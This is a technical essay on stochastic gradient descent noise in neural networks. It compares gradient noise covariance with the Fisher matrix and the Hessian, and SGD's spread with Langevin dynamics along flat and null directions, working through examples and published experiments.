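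Statisticians have long known that parameters are hard to estimate at such points. Rotnitzky, Cox and colleagues study models with one parameter whose Fisher information is zero at a single value. In the example above, n observations determine θ³ with an error of about n^(−1/2), so near zero they determine θ only to within about n^(−1/6). With a million observations, the error is about 0.1, compared with about 0.001 in a regular model.

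A null direction therefore does not necessarily lead to other equally good solutions. The fourth premise requires only the converse, that the directions leading to other equally good solutions are null, but this can also be false.

### A flat direction that receives noise

A direction is flat if the average loss does not change along it. The loss can stay constant while the predictions change, provided that the new predictions are as bad as the old ones. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent standard normal inputs, and let the model be

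f = cos θ · x₁ + sin θ · x₂

The target y has mean 0 and variance 1 and is unrelated to both inputs. Each value of θ gives a different function, but with the loss (y − f)²/2, the expected loss is (1 + 1)/2 = 1 everywhere on the circle.

The derivative of f with respect to θ is f′ = −sin θ · x₁ + cos θ · x₂, which is also a standard normal variable independent of f. The Fisher matrix is the average of f′², which is 1, so the flat direction is not null. The gradient on one example is −(y − f)f′. Its mean is zero, and its variance is the product of the averages of (y − f)² and f′², which is 2 × 1 = 2.

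SGD with fresh examples at each step is therefore a pure random walk in θ. Each step has variance 2η²/B, which is 0.002 rad² for η = 0.1 and B = 10. After 10,000 steps the variance is 20 rad², so the standard deviation is about 4.5 radians, roughly 70% of a full turn.

The random walk matches a rule in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (Pashakhanloo, 2025), which studies networks that keep learning after they reach their best performance. The rate of diffusion is proportional to η² if the noise at a solution has a component along the set of solutions. Otherwise, any diffusion comes from noise at nearby points, and its rate is proportional to η³.

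Despite this walk, SGD approximates the posterior poorly in this case. In a fixed sample of a million examples, chance correlations make the loss vary by about 0.001 from one side of the circle to the other. The posterior has a temperature of 10⁻⁶, so it concentrates within a few hundredths of a radian of the angle with the lowest loss. The spread of SGD along the circle corresponds to a temperature of η/B = 0.01, which is large compared with the variation in loss, so SGD covers the circle almost evenly.

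*Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique* (Nagayasu and Watanabe, 2020) derives the free energy when a finite number of distributions happen to tie for the best fit. In its example, a logistic curve fits a symmetric hump equally badly from the left and from the right. The expected free energy gains a term −μ√n, where n is the number of examples and μ depends on how differently the best distributions fit the same data. With a million examples, √n is about 70 times log n, so unless μ is very small, this term is much larger in magnitude than the learning-coefficient term, which grows as log n.

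### When flat and null directions coincide

The curvature of the loss explains how the flat circle can receive noise. For squared error it has two parts:

H = E[f′²] − E[(y − f)f″]

The first part is the Fisher matrix. On the circle, f″ = −f, so the second part contributes −1 and cancels the first exactly. If the model could represent the true function, the residual y − f at the best fit would be noise uncorrelated with any function of the inputs, so the second part would be zero.

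Flat and null directions therefore agree if the true distribution is realizable, which means that some parameter reproduces it exactly. The expected loss exceeds its lowest possible value by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the truth, which is zero only when the two are the same. Every best parameter therefore gives the true distribution. Predictions cannot change along a valley of such parameters, so every direction along the valley is null. Realizability also implies that H = F at each best parameter, so a direction has zero curvature there exactly when it is null. This agreement extends only to second order. For θ³z, for example, the loss has no curvature at zero but still rises as θ⁶/2.

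In *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, the noise is proportional to the Hessian because the setting is realizable, meaning that the models can reproduce the relationship that generated the data. Those models are also linear in their inputs. The circle model is linear in its inputs too, but it cannot reproduce the relationship that generated its data, and its noise variance is 2 where its Hessian is 0.

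The same distinction arises in *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Zantedeschi and Muthuraman, 2026), which projects the noise covariance onto the identifiable directions. For likelihoods, the paper defines these as the range of the Hessian "or equivalently" that of the Fisher matrix. The two ranges are the same at the optimum of a correctly specified model. But on the circle, the range of the Hessian contains only the zero vector, so projecting onto it would remove all the noise that drives the random walk.

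The directions along a valley are null whenever all the best parameters give the same distribution, even if that distribution is wrong. This condition, called essential uniqueness, is weaker than realizability. Nagayasu and Watanabe show that it follows from the variance condition behind the free energy expansion, which bounds the mean square of the log-likelihood ratio by a fixed multiple of the excess loss. Between two best parameters the excess loss is zero, so the mean square is also zero and the two distributions agree. SGD therefore receives no noise along a valley wherever the variance condition holds.

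Essential uniqueness does not guarantee that gradient noise vanishes in a direction where the loss merely has no curvature. In an example from Watanabe (2010), *Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory*, the data are two independent standard normal variables, and the model is a Gaussian with mean (a, √(a⁴ − a² + 1)). The squared distance of this mean from the origin is a⁴ + 1, so the excess loss is a⁴/2, which has a single minimum at a = 0 and no curvature there. But as a passes through zero, the mean moves at unit speed, perpendicular to the line from the origin, so the Fisher matrix and the variance of the per-example gradient are both 1. Watanabe's renormalizable condition excludes this case because it requires the excess loss to be at least a fixed multiple of the divergence from the best distribution, which here is about a²/2. When the condition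 holds, the curvature is at least a fixed multiple of vᵀFv, so a direction without curvature must be null.

A null direction of the Fisher matrix can still have curvature in the loss when the truth is not realizable. Suppose the model predicts f = w² for a target with mean −1. Its best fit is w = 0, where the derivative of f is zero. The direction is therefore null and every per-example gradient vanishes, so SGD can settle at this minimum without jitter, even though the curvature of the loss there is 2.

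*The Local Learning Coefficient (2023)* notes that realizability holds by construction when a target network generates the labels, but that it is unclear how reasonable the weaker variance condition is for real data. For two kinds of valley, the absence of gradient noise along the valley does not depend on whether that condition is reasonable. One kind comes from symmetries of the architecture, such as the softmax shift, which leave the predictions unchanged for any data. The other arises when a network fits every training target exactly under squared error. All the best parameters then give the same outputs on the training inputs, so J(x)v = 0 along the valley.

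Valleys like the circle depend on a coincidence in the data. If the target had a correlation of 0.1 with x₁, the expected loss would be 1 − 0.1 cos θ, with a single minimum at θ = 0. At the same learning rate and batch size, SGD would mostly stay within about 0.3 radians of it.

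## How closely gradient noise follows the Fisher matrix

The argument's third premise is that the covariance C of SGD's gradient noise is proportional to the Fisher matrix F. The premise is unnecessary for exactly null directions, because every per-example gradient is orthogonal to them. Along a nearly null direction, though, the amount of noise depends on how closely C follows F.

### When the covariance, the Fisher matrix and the Hessian agree

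Suppose that the model at some parameter w\* generates the data, and that there are enough examples for sample averages to equal expectations. The gradient on an example z is −s(z), where s is the score. Its mean is zero at w\*, because w\* minimises the expected loss, so the noise covariance is

C(w\*) = E[s(z) s(z)ᵀ]

This average runs over the data distribution. Here that is also the model's own distribution, so C(w\*) = F(w\*).

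For the Hessian H, we differentiate the loss on one example twice:

−∇² log p = s sᵀ − (∇²p)/p

The average of the first term is again F. The average of the second is the integral of ∇²p over all possible examples. Probabilities always integrate to 1, so their second derivatives integrate to zero. Therefore H(w\*) = F(w\*). Zantedeschi and Muthuraman treat the equality C = F = H as the special case of a correct model. In general, they distinguish C from H and describe the uncertainty of an estimate by the "sandwich" H⁻¹CH⁻¹, which reduces to F⁻¹ when the three are equal.

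*The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018) applied the equality to neural networks as an approximation. Late in training, the noise is much larger than the mean gradient, and if the parameters are also close to their true values, C, F and H should be roughly equal.

### What breaks the equality

If the model is wrong, C and F can differ even with unlimited data. *On the interplay between noise and curvature and its effect on optimization* (Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of estimating the mean of a Gaussian when the model fixes its covariance at the identity. F and H are then the identity, while C is the actual covariance of the data. If the data have variance 4 in one direction and 0.01 in another, so does the gradient noise, although the Fisher information is 1 in both.

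Thomas and colleagues also bound the distance between C and F by a multiple of the χ² divergence of the data from the model. This divergence can be large even when the loss is close to its minimum. If a classifier gives probability 10⁻⁶ to an answer that occurs 1% of the time, its excess loss is only 0.08, but the χ² divergence is about 100. High accuracy doesn't reliably indicate a small divergence either. In *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019), the misspecified logistic regressions classified at least 85% of cases correctly, while the well-specified one classified only 73% correctly.

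C can have a much lower rank than F when data is limited. In a ten-class classifier, each training example contributes one gradient to C but up to nine independent directions to F. With 50,000 examples, the rank of C is at most 49,999, while the rank of F can reach 450,000 if the network has enough parameters. In such a network, SGD has no noise along many directions that change the predictions on the training inputs.

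Gradient noise can also differ more from the Fisher matrix farther from the minimum. Suppose we fit a slope w to data y = w\*x + e, where x and e are independent standard normal variables. The Fisher information F and the Hessian H are both 1 at every w. At a distance δ from w\*, the gradient on one example is (δx − e)x, which has variance 1 + 2δ². At δ = 3, the noise variance is 19 times the Fisher information.

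The remaining difference is that SGD uses the observed labels, while F averages over labels drawn from the model. Consider a binary classifier that gives probability p to an example's observed label. With respect to the classifier's log-odds, the squared gradient is (1 − p)² and the Fisher information is p(1 − p), so their ratio is (1 − p)/p. This ratio is 99 at p = 0.01. At p = 0.99, when the classifier is confident and right, it is about 0.01, because nearly all the Fisher information comes from the label that the example does not have.

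None of these differences adds gradient noise along the null directions of a Fisher matrix computed on the training inputs.

### Other sources of motion along null directions

Explicitly injected noise, as in Langevin dynamics, does move the parameters along null directions, and so does weight decay, though not randomly.

Adam's coordinate-wise rescaling can also add noise along the null directions. Thomas and colleagues show that rescaling the gradient by a matrix M turns a noise covariance C into MCMᵀ. For example, in the model f = xy at the point (1, 1), doubling the gradient's second coordinate turns noise along (1, 1) into noise along (1, 2), which has a component along the null direction (1, −1).

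### Measurements and noise-replacement experiments

Thomas and colleagues computed C, F and H exactly in small image classifiers, after shrinking the images to 7 × 7 grey pixels to make this feasible. Early in training H was poorly aligned with C and F, but all three soon reached a very high cosine similarity. F and H were also close in size, while C was larger. A few confident mistakes could explain C's larger size, since they raise C far more than F.

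A high cosine is weak evidence that two matrices agree in nearly flat directions, because it depends mostly on the largest eigenvalues. Two diagonal matrices with entries (100, 1) and (100, 0.01) have a cosine of 0.99995, although they differ a hundredfold in the second direction.

*On the Noisy Gradient Descent that Generalizes as SGD* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments from 2019 that replaced SGD's sampling noise with Gaussian noise. Each step used the gradient on the whole training set plus this noise, with covariance C/B in one version and "Fisher" covariance F/B in another. Both versions reached about the same test accuracy as SGD on the FashionMNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 image datasets.

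However, their "Fisher" matrix used the observed labels, so it differed from C only by the outer product of the mean gradient with itself. The experiments therefore did not test noise with the true Fisher covariance. They also could not show whether noise along null directions matters, because each noise vector was a random combination of per-example gradients and had no component along those directions.

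### Squared error: noise proportional to the loss

For squared error, Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, derive a more specific approximation. Let L be half the mean squared error, and let rᵢ be the residual on example i, the network's output minus the target. The gradient on that example is rᵢ∇fᵢ. Near a minimum the mean gradient is negligible, so

C ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ² ∇fᵢ ∇fᵢᵀ

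Mori and colleagues then assume that the squared residuals are uncorrelated with the matrices ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ, which lets them average the two factors separately. The average of rᵢ² is 2L, and the average of ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ is the Fisher matrix on the training inputs. Finally, they replace the Fisher matrix with the Hessian at the minimum, neglecting the part of the Hessian that depends on the residuals:

C ≈ 2L F ≈ 2L H

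For a batch of size B, the noise covariance is therefore about (2L/B)H. If the residuals have variance 1, as the Gaussian model assumes, then 2L = 1 and the formula gives C = F = H. When the network fits every example exactly, the noise is zero but the Hessian generally is not.

To test the assumption about residuals, Mori and colleagues trained a network to distinguish even from odd handwritten digits. They compared the eigenvalues of the exact and factorised averages at the start of training and after 50 and 500 passes through the data. The eigenvalues matched each time, except for the exponentially small ones. In two larger networks, the total noise, summed over all directions, was roughly proportional to the loss late in training. The noisiest directions dominate this sum.

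Mori and colleagues infer that SGD is frozen along flat directions. This inference depends on the last step of their derivation, which replaces the Fisher matrix F with the Hessian H. The circle model, f = cos θ · x₁ + sin θ · x₂ with a target unrelated to the inputs, shows how this step can fail. In this model L = 1 and F = 1, so 2L F gives the exact noise variance, 2. But H = 0, so 2L H gives no noise. Mori and colleagues justify the replacement by citing evidence that the neglected term does not contribute to the large eigenvalues of the Hessian. That evidence does not cover directions where the curvature is close to zero.

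### Superlinear scaling under cross-entropy

In Mori and colleagues' formula, the noise in each direction is proportional to the curvature at a fixed loss. *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) also proves, for the model it analyses, that noise variance is proportional to curvature up to constants. Zhang, Yang and Tu reported in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* (February 2026) that this proportionality can fail in trained networks.

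Their main objection to the Fisher approximation concerns the second term of the Hessian, (∇²p)/p. This term averages to zero over outputs sampled from the model, but an ordinary dataset has only one fixed label for each input, so the term need not cancel. They also point out that networks of rectified linear units lack some of the derivatives that the proof uses.

Another objection is that C and H have different units. Doubling the loss function doubles H but quadruples C, so no universal constant can relate them. C = H can still hold for a correct model, because the log-likelihood has a fixed scale. The formula C ≈ 2L H is also consistent with this scaling, because L and H both double and their product quadruples.

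Zhang and colleagues derive a different relation by pairing each example with a similar one from the same class. Swapping the two changes a layer's input, and a small change to that layer's weights would have the same effect on its output. The two gradients then differ by approximately hᵢ times that weight change, where hᵢ is the Hessian of the loss on example i. If the equivalent weight changes are about equally large in every direction, C is proportional to the average of hᵢ², whereas H is the average of hᵢ.

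This suggests fitting a power law in which the noise along an eigenvector of H is proportional to h^γ, where h is the curvature in that direction. If no hᵢ has a negative eigenvalue, γ should lie between 1 and 2. The lower limit holds because hᵢ² is at most hᵢ times the largest curvature of any example. The upper limit holds because the average of a square is at least the square of the average.

The experiments used small fully connected and convolutional networks, trained on the MNIST digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs with 3, 6 or 10 classes. Zhang and colleagues measured C and H for the weights of a single fully connected layer. With ten classes, the exponents γ were:

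| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.14 | 0.96 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.31 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 1.51 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 1.08 | 1.01 |

Across all class counts, γ ranged from 1.08 to 1.51 for cross-entropy and from 0.96 to 1.12 for squared error. Values just below 1 are possible because the theoretical limits are approximate. In a deeper network, γ decreased layer by layer towards the output, and the layers together need not follow a single power law.

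The binary classifier above shows how cross-entropy can produce an exponent above 1. When the classifier assigns the correct label a probability p close to 1, the curvature with respect to the log-odds is about 1 − p, while the squared gradient is (1 − p)². If one direction in parameter space affects only examples with p = 0.99 and another affects only examples with p = 0.9999, then, other things being equal, the second has a hundredth of the curvature but a ten-thousandth of the noise, which corresponds to γ = 2. This cannot explain the difference between the two losses, because the squared-error networks also had a softmax output, which makes the curvature fall roughly as (1 − p)² and the squared gradient as (1 − p)⁴, again corresponding to γ = 2.

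Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the curvature of individual examples. Under cross-entropy, the size of an example's largest curvature is correlated with how closely the direction of that curvature matches the eigenvectors of H, while under squared error the two are nearly independent. To test this explanation, they took the examples with the strongest curvature and replaced the largest eigenvalue of each example's Hessian with the group's average. This lowered γ towards 1 for cross-entropy and had little effect for squared error. They regard the underlying mechanism as an open question.

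### Noise along nearly flat directions

If γ is above 1, nearly flat directions receive even less noise than the Fisher approximation predicts. At γ = 1, a direction with a ten-thousandth of a reference direction's curvature has 10⁻⁴ of that direction's noise. At γ = 1.5 it has 10⁻⁶, a hundred times less. At γ = 1.08, the lowest cross-entropy exponent, it has about 5 × 10⁻⁵, or half the γ = 1 value. Langevin dynamics would give both directions the same noise.

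Applying the power law to eigenvalues this small is an extrapolation. In layers with about 2,500 weights, Zhang and colleagues fitted only the 200 to 1,500 directions with the greatest curvature, leaving out the near-zero eigenvalues for numerical stability. The limits on γ also assume that no example has negative curvature, which is false in the circle model.

For classifiers, we can bound the noise without a power law. Suppose that the network gives the observed label of every training example a probability of at least q. The observed label then contributes at least q times its squared gradient to that example's Fisher information, and the other labels cannot contribute a negative amount. Averaging over the training set gives, for any direction v,

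vᵀCv ≤ vᵀFv / q

A ten-class network with 100% training accuracy gives each correct label a probability above 1/10, so its noise variance in any direction is less than ten times the Fisher information in that direction. SGD therefore adds very little noise along nearly null directions and none along exactly null ones, whether or not C equals F. The bound still allows a lot of noise in directions where the loss is nearly flat but the predictions change. Where both the curvature and the Fisher information are small, the noise could be far below the bound, depending on how C scales in the part of the spectrum excluded from the fits.

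## How far SGD and Langevin dynamics spread along nearly flat directions

Parameters can spread out along a nearly flat direction even when the noise there is weak, because the loss also pulls them back only weakly and small random steps can add up over a long run. If the loss is quadratic along the direction, we can calculate how far they spread.

### The variance after k steps

Let w be the distance from the minimum along a direction of curvature h. The gradient is hw, and minibatch sampling adds an error ξ with variance c/B, where c is the variance of the per-example gradients along that direction. One SGD step gives

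wₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηh)wₜ − ηξₜ

Start many runs from the same point, draw the minibatches independently, and let V be the variance of w across runs. Each step shrinks the existing spread and adds a fixed amount:

Vₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηh)²Vₜ + η²c/B

Since V₀ = 0, summing the geometric series gives

V_k = (η²c/B) · [1 − (1 − ηh)^(2k)] / [1 − (1 − ηh)²]

When ηh is small, the denominator is about 2ηh and the power is about e^(−2ηhk), so

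V_k ≈ (ηc/2Bh)(1 − e^(−2ηhk))

Near the best fit of a correct model, the noise equals the curvature. Setting c = h cancels the h in the prefactor:

SGD: V_k ≈ (η/2B)(1 − e^(−2ηhk))

Langevin dynamics adds noise of variance 2ηT at each step in place of η²c/B, so its prefactor keeps the h:

Langevin: V_k ≈ (T/h)(1 − e^(−2ηhk))

Take η = 0.1, B = 10 and k = 10,000, and set T = η/(2B) = 0.005, which is the temperature of the posterior for 200 examples. The variances are then:

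| Curvature h | SGD | Langevin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.00001 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 |

At h = 1, where the small-step approximation is about 5% too low, the exact formula gives 0.0053 for both processes. At h = 10⁻⁶, the standard deviation is 3.2 for Langevin dynamics and 0.0032 for SGD. The two formulas contain the same exponential, so after any number of steps the ratio of the SGD variance to the Langevin variance is ηh/(2BT), which equals h with these settings.

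### The order of the limits

In any direction with positive curvature, SGD's variance eventually reaches η/(2B), or 0.005. The time this takes is about 1/(2ηh) steps, which is 5 steps at h = 1, 500 at h = 0.01 and 5 million at h = 10⁻⁶. Long before then, the variance is about η²hk/B, which goes to zero with h. The result therefore depends on which limit we take first:

- If k goes to infinity and then h goes to zero, the variance tends to η/(2B).
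- If h goes to zero and then k goes to infinity, the variance is zero.

This explains how SGD can have a stationary distribution that is equally wide in every direction, yet not spread along flat directions in a run of fixed length. The flat directions here are those where h is well below 1/(2ηk), which is 5 × 10⁻⁴ in the example.

The non-zero limit also requires the noise to be exactly proportional to the curvature. If the noise falls faster than the curvature, as the superlinear scaling under cross-entropy suggests, the variance goes to zero whichever limit is taken first. With c = h^1.5, the eventual variance at h = 10⁻⁶ is 5 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 0.005 for proportional noise.

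The noise also depends on how well the model fits the data. For squared error, c is roughly 2Lh, so the eventual variance is roughly ηL/B, which vanishes when the network fits every example exactly. *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks* (Gross, Raulf and Räth, 2024) confirms this for linear regression with more parameters than examples, where the weights stop fluctuating once training reaches its stationary state.

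*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) reports something similar for networks with several linear layers. Without label noise, SGD and full gradient descent both end with a single value for the strength of each mode (a pattern that the network learns). With label noise, the strengths approximately follow a Boltzmann distribution (of the form exp(−L/T)) at finite times, but according to the paper they probably also collapse to a single value in the long run.

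### A temperature for each direction

Under a density proportional to exp(−L/T), a direction of curvature h has variance T/h. Multiplying the variance by the curvature therefore recovers the temperature. For SGD with c = h, this effective temperature is

T_eff = h · η/(2B) = ηh/(2B)

The product is 0.005 at h = 1, 5 × 10⁻⁵ at h = 0.01 and 5 × 10⁻⁹ at h = 10⁻⁶, so it goes to zero with the curvature. These are the stationary values, and the product is smaller before the variance saturates.

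*Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (Itin, 2026) also assigns a separate temperature to each mode of fluctuation, in networks whose predictions do not change when certain groups of weights are rescaled. The temperatures are equal only if the noise is isotropic. The analysis covers stationary modes with positive curvature, and Itin notes that flat directions need separate treatment.

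Under Langevin dynamics, reducing the curvature in a direction a hundredfold makes the cloud of parameters ten times as wide in that direction, which adds log 10, or about 2.3, to its entropy. The same reduction leaves SGD's stationary width and entropy unchanged, because SGD's temperature in that direction falls in proportion to the curvature. So the width of SGD's cloud does not show how flat the loss is, even in a direction where SGD has had time to reach its full spread.

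### Minibatches drawn in epochs

The calculation so far assumes independent minibatches, but most training shuffles the data and uses each example once per epoch. *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2023) shows that this further reduces the spread in nearly flat directions.

If an epoch has M minibatches and the parameters barely move during it, the minibatch gradients average to the full gradient, so their errors sum to zero. An error in one direction early in the epoch therefore makes errors in the opposite direction more likely later. Along a direction with no curvature, the parameters move away from their starting point and return to it by the end of the epoch. After a fraction u of the epoch, their variance is about (η²c/B)Mu(1 − u), which averages to (η²c/B)M/6 over the epoch. This variance does not build up from one epoch to the next.

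Without momentum, the two regimes in Kühn and Rosenow's formula meet at curvature h = 3/(ηM). Well above this curvature, the loss pulls the parameters back faster than the sampling does, so the variance is the same as with independent minibatches. Well below it, the variance is about (η²c/B)M/6. If c is proportional to h, this variance is also proportional to h, and more training does not raise it.

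With η = 0.1, B = 10 and 10,000 training examples, M is 1,000 and the change occurs at h = 0.03. At h = 0.01, the long-run variance is about 0.0013 instead of 0.005. At h = 10⁻⁶, it is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, roughly a sixtieth of the variance that independent minibatches produce in 10,000 steps.

Kühn and Rosenow tested their formula on LeNet, a convolutional network with about 137,000 parameters. They trained it on CIFAR-10 until it classified every training image correctly, then recorded its weights for another 20 epochs, or 20,000 steps. The weights were still drifting at a nearly constant velocity, so they subtracted this drift before measuring the variance along the 5,000 most curved directions. Only about 35 of these directions had curvatures above the crossover. Below it, the variance was proportional to the curvature to the power 1.08, close to the predicted power of 1.

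Kühn and Rosenow then drew minibatches with replacement, which makes the minibatches independent. The variance was now constant over a wider range of curvatures and fell only at the smallest ones. They attribute this fall to the finite length of the run, which fits the calculation above. The learning rate was 7 × 10⁻⁴, and momentum of 0.9 raised the effective learning rate to about 7 × 10⁻³. At the smallest curvature they measured, about 0.005, a displacement takes around 29,000 steps to decay, which is longer than the whole recording.

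Directions with low curvature at the solution can still matter for the network's predictions. When Kühn and Rosenow removed the weight vector's components along the 35 most curved directions, test accuracy fell from 63% to 54%. Removing about 7,000 components reduced it to 10%, which is chance level. This also limits the quadratic calculation, because a direction that is nearly flat at the minimum may not stay flat over the distances Langevin dynamics would cover.

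### The inverse variance–flatness relation

Researchers had already noticed that SGD moves less in flatter directions. Feng and Tu (2020), in *How neural networks find generalizable solutions*, trained a small network on the MNIST digits and studied the 2,500 weights between its two hidden layers. They recorded these weights for ten epochs late in training and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the weights varied most. The weights drifted steadily in the leading direction and moved like a random walk in the others. More than 90% of the variance outside the leading direction was in the first few dozen of these other directions.

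For each direction, Feng and Tu measured the flatness F, the width of the interval in which the loss stays below e ≈ 2.72 times its minimum. SGD's variance along each direction was roughly proportional to F⁻⁴, for several batch sizes and learning rates. If the loss is close to quadratic, the curvature is proportional to F⁻², so Langevin dynamics at equilibrium would give a variance proportional to F². A direction twice as flat as another would then have four times the variance under Langevin dynamics, but it had about one-sixteenth the variance under SGD.

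Feng and Tu's explanation was that each minibatch has its own loss function, with its minimum in a slightly different place, and that these functions pull less strongly on the weights in flatter directions. The loss also returns the weights to the minimum too slowly to matter over ten epochs, so the variance depends only on the strength of the gradient noise. The linear model behaves the same way before it saturates. Its variance is η²hk/B, which is proportional to F⁻². Feng and Tu's theory also gave an exponent of −2, although they measured −4.

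Part of the gap may come from using principal component analysis to measure it. Kühn and Rosenow simulated SGD in 2,500 dimensions with the same curvature and noise in every direction, yet principal component analysis of a 12,000-step run still showed large apparent differences between directions. The method selects the directions in which the weights happened to vary most during the run, so chance fluctuations inflate the variance measured along the top components.

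They found a similar effect in the first layer of LeNet. The variance was proportional to the curvature raised to the power 1.02 along the eigenvectors of the Hessian, and to the power 1.54 along the principal components of the same weights. The corresponding exponents for flatness are about −2.0 and −3.1. Noise that falls faster than the curvature would also steepen the relation.

Other work starts from the fact that SGD is not in equilibrium. *Stochastic Gradient Descent and Anomaly of Variance-flatness Relation in Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) calls the inverse variance-flatness relation counter-intuitive and explains it by decomposing SGD's dynamics. Gross and colleagues describe the idea that the effective energy is the loss divided by a noise strength that depends on direction. In the linear model with c = h, this division gives the same curvature in every direction, which explains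 equal widths but not widths that shrink as the loss gets flatter. An inverse relation appears in this model only if the run is short, sampling is done in epochs, or the noise is not proportional to curvature.

Gross and colleagues derive the relation in a two-layer linear network with noisy labels and more examples than parameters. The relation does not appear in a single-layer network, because the loss is effectively equally curved in all directions. In the two-layer network, the coupling between the layers makes the loss steeper in some directions, and the weights fluctuate more in those directions.

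### Growing variance in small networks

Ignashin and colleagues attribute the inverse relation to finite training time. They also report that the variance along nearly flat directions keeps growing, which they describe as diffusion along valleys. This seems to contradict the proof that SGD has no noise along null directions.

They trained each network with SGD, refined the result with full-batch gradient descent and used the endpoint as a reference. They then started many SGD runs from that point, drawing minibatches with replacement, and measured the variance across runs along each eigenvector of the Hessian.

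One network was an MNIST classifier with 386 parameters, and 1,000 runs started from it. Its largest curvature was about 6, and most of the others were close to zero or slightly negative. The other network was a language model with about 960 parameters, trained to replace each character of Shakespeare's text with the next one in the alphabet. Its largest curvature was about 217. In both networks, the variance levelled off in sharply curved directions and kept rising in nearly flat ones.

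A third experiment, on a 6.6-million-parameter language model, covered only 20 directions, with curvatures between 46.5 and 55.8. According to the paper, diffusion could not be tested directly at this scale because the reference point still had directions of negative curvature. The evidence for growth along flat directions therefore comes from the two small networks.

In the sharp directions, the large model behaved much as the linear model predicts. The eventual variance was about the same in all 20 directions and roughly proportional to the learning rate. At η = 0.01, a continuous-time approximation that used SGD's own noise underestimated this variance by about 23%. The exact formula for V_k predicts a shortfall of this size, because the approximation drops a factor of 1 − ηh/2, which is about 0.75 here.

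For the nearly flat directions, Ignashin and colleagues give the growth law

V_k ≈ γη²k(h + ε)

where γ is a constant that relates the noise to the curvature. If ε = 0 and γ = 1/B, this is the early growth of the linear model. At h = 0, all the growth comes from ε.

The derivation in their appendix first obtains V_k ≈ η²kd, where d is the variance of the minibatch gradient along the direction. It then replaces d with γ(h + ε), because d was approximately proportional to h in directions of positive curvature. Where the curvature is slightly negative, γh would be a negative variance, and a small positive ε prevents this. According to the appendix, ε is "necessary only for the regularization of negative eigenvalues". It corrects an approximate fit and does not establish a minimum level of noise in every flat direction.

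The two versions of the law give different predictions for exactly null directions. For example, d = 0 along the softmax direction that raises all the output biases equally, so the original law correctly predicts no growth there. The simplified law with ε > 0 predicts growth, which cannot occur. The observations do not contradict the proof as long as the directions with growing variance are not exactly null.

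We would also expect the variance to grow in directions that are only nearly null. With c = h = 10⁻⁶, SGD's variance rises almost linearly throughout the 10,000 steps of the earlier example. A plot of it would look like diffusion, but Langevin dynamics spreads a million times as much. Ignashin and colleagues call the diffusion coefficient very small, and explain that the runs separate noticeably because there are so many nearly flat directions. For example, a million directions with a variance of 10⁻⁵ each would put the runs a root-mean-square distance of about 3 from their starting point.

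Some of the growth could come from directions that are flat but not null. In the circle model, SGD performs a random walk even though the expected loss is the same at every angle. The slightly negative curvatures in the MNIST network suggest that something similar happens there. The Fisher matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so in those directions the part of the Hessian that depends on the residuals must outweigh the Fisher part. In other directions, the two parts could nearly cancel, leaving the loss flat but the noise substantial.

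The full variance equation of Ignashin and colleagues includes another possible source of spread along flat directions. When the parameters are displaced in a sharp direction, a minibatch can push them along a flat one if the minibatch's Hessian links the two. The variance of the sharp displacements is proportional to η, which leads to the slower η³ rate in Pashakhanloo's rule. The published growth law omits this source because the measured links between directions were small.

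Separating these explanations would require comparing the growth in each direction with the Fisher information there. The experiments sort directions by curvature alone, which does not distinguish a null direction from one like the circle. The way minibatches are drawn also matters. When Ignashin and colleagues repeated the MNIST runs with minibatches drawn without replacement, the variance was much smaller, in line with Kühn and Rosenow's theory.

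### A two-parameter mixture

The tutorial *Stochastic Gradient Descent Distribution versus Posterior* gives an example small enough to check by hand. Its singular model draws a number from N(0, 1) with probability 1 − a and from N(b, 1) with probability a. When b is small, the model depends on its parameters mainly through the product ab. The gradients therefore point mostly along (b, a), and the perpendicular direction (a, −b) is nearly null.

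In the tutorial, SGD ran for 300,000 steps with η = 0.1 and B = 10. Excluding the first 10,000 steps, the variances along the two main axes of the resulting cloud were 0.0005 and 0.0045. The tutorial's formula omits the learning rate. With it restored, the formula predicts 0.0004 and 0.0052, roughly matching the measured variances.

The predicted directions do not match the measured ones. The long axis of the cloud lies at 57° to the a-axis, while the prediction puts it at 179°, almost along the a-axis. Much of this disagreement may come from the code, which computes H⁻¹C, a generally non-symmetric matrix, and passes it to a routine that assumes symmetry. The predicted axes and the division of the variance between them are therefore unreliable.

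The total variance avoids this problem. If we multiply the stationary equation SH + HS = (η/B)C by H⁻¹ and take the trace, we get

tr(S) = (η/2B) tr(H⁻¹C)

The routine's two eigenvalues have the same sum as the diagonal entries of H⁻¹C/(2B), so their total is correct except that it leaves out the learning rate. Including the learning rate gives a predicted total of 0.0056, and the measured value is 0.0050.

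We can also find the expected long axis without the code, from the mean of the SGD iterates, a = 0.308 and b = 0.200. At that point, the noisy direction (b, a) makes an angle of 57.0° with the a-axis, and the measured angle of the cloud's long axis was 57.1°. The cloud is longest along the direction with the strongest gradient noise and narrowest along the nearly null direction. The tutorial's text suggests the opposite, that SGD spreads too widely along flat directions.

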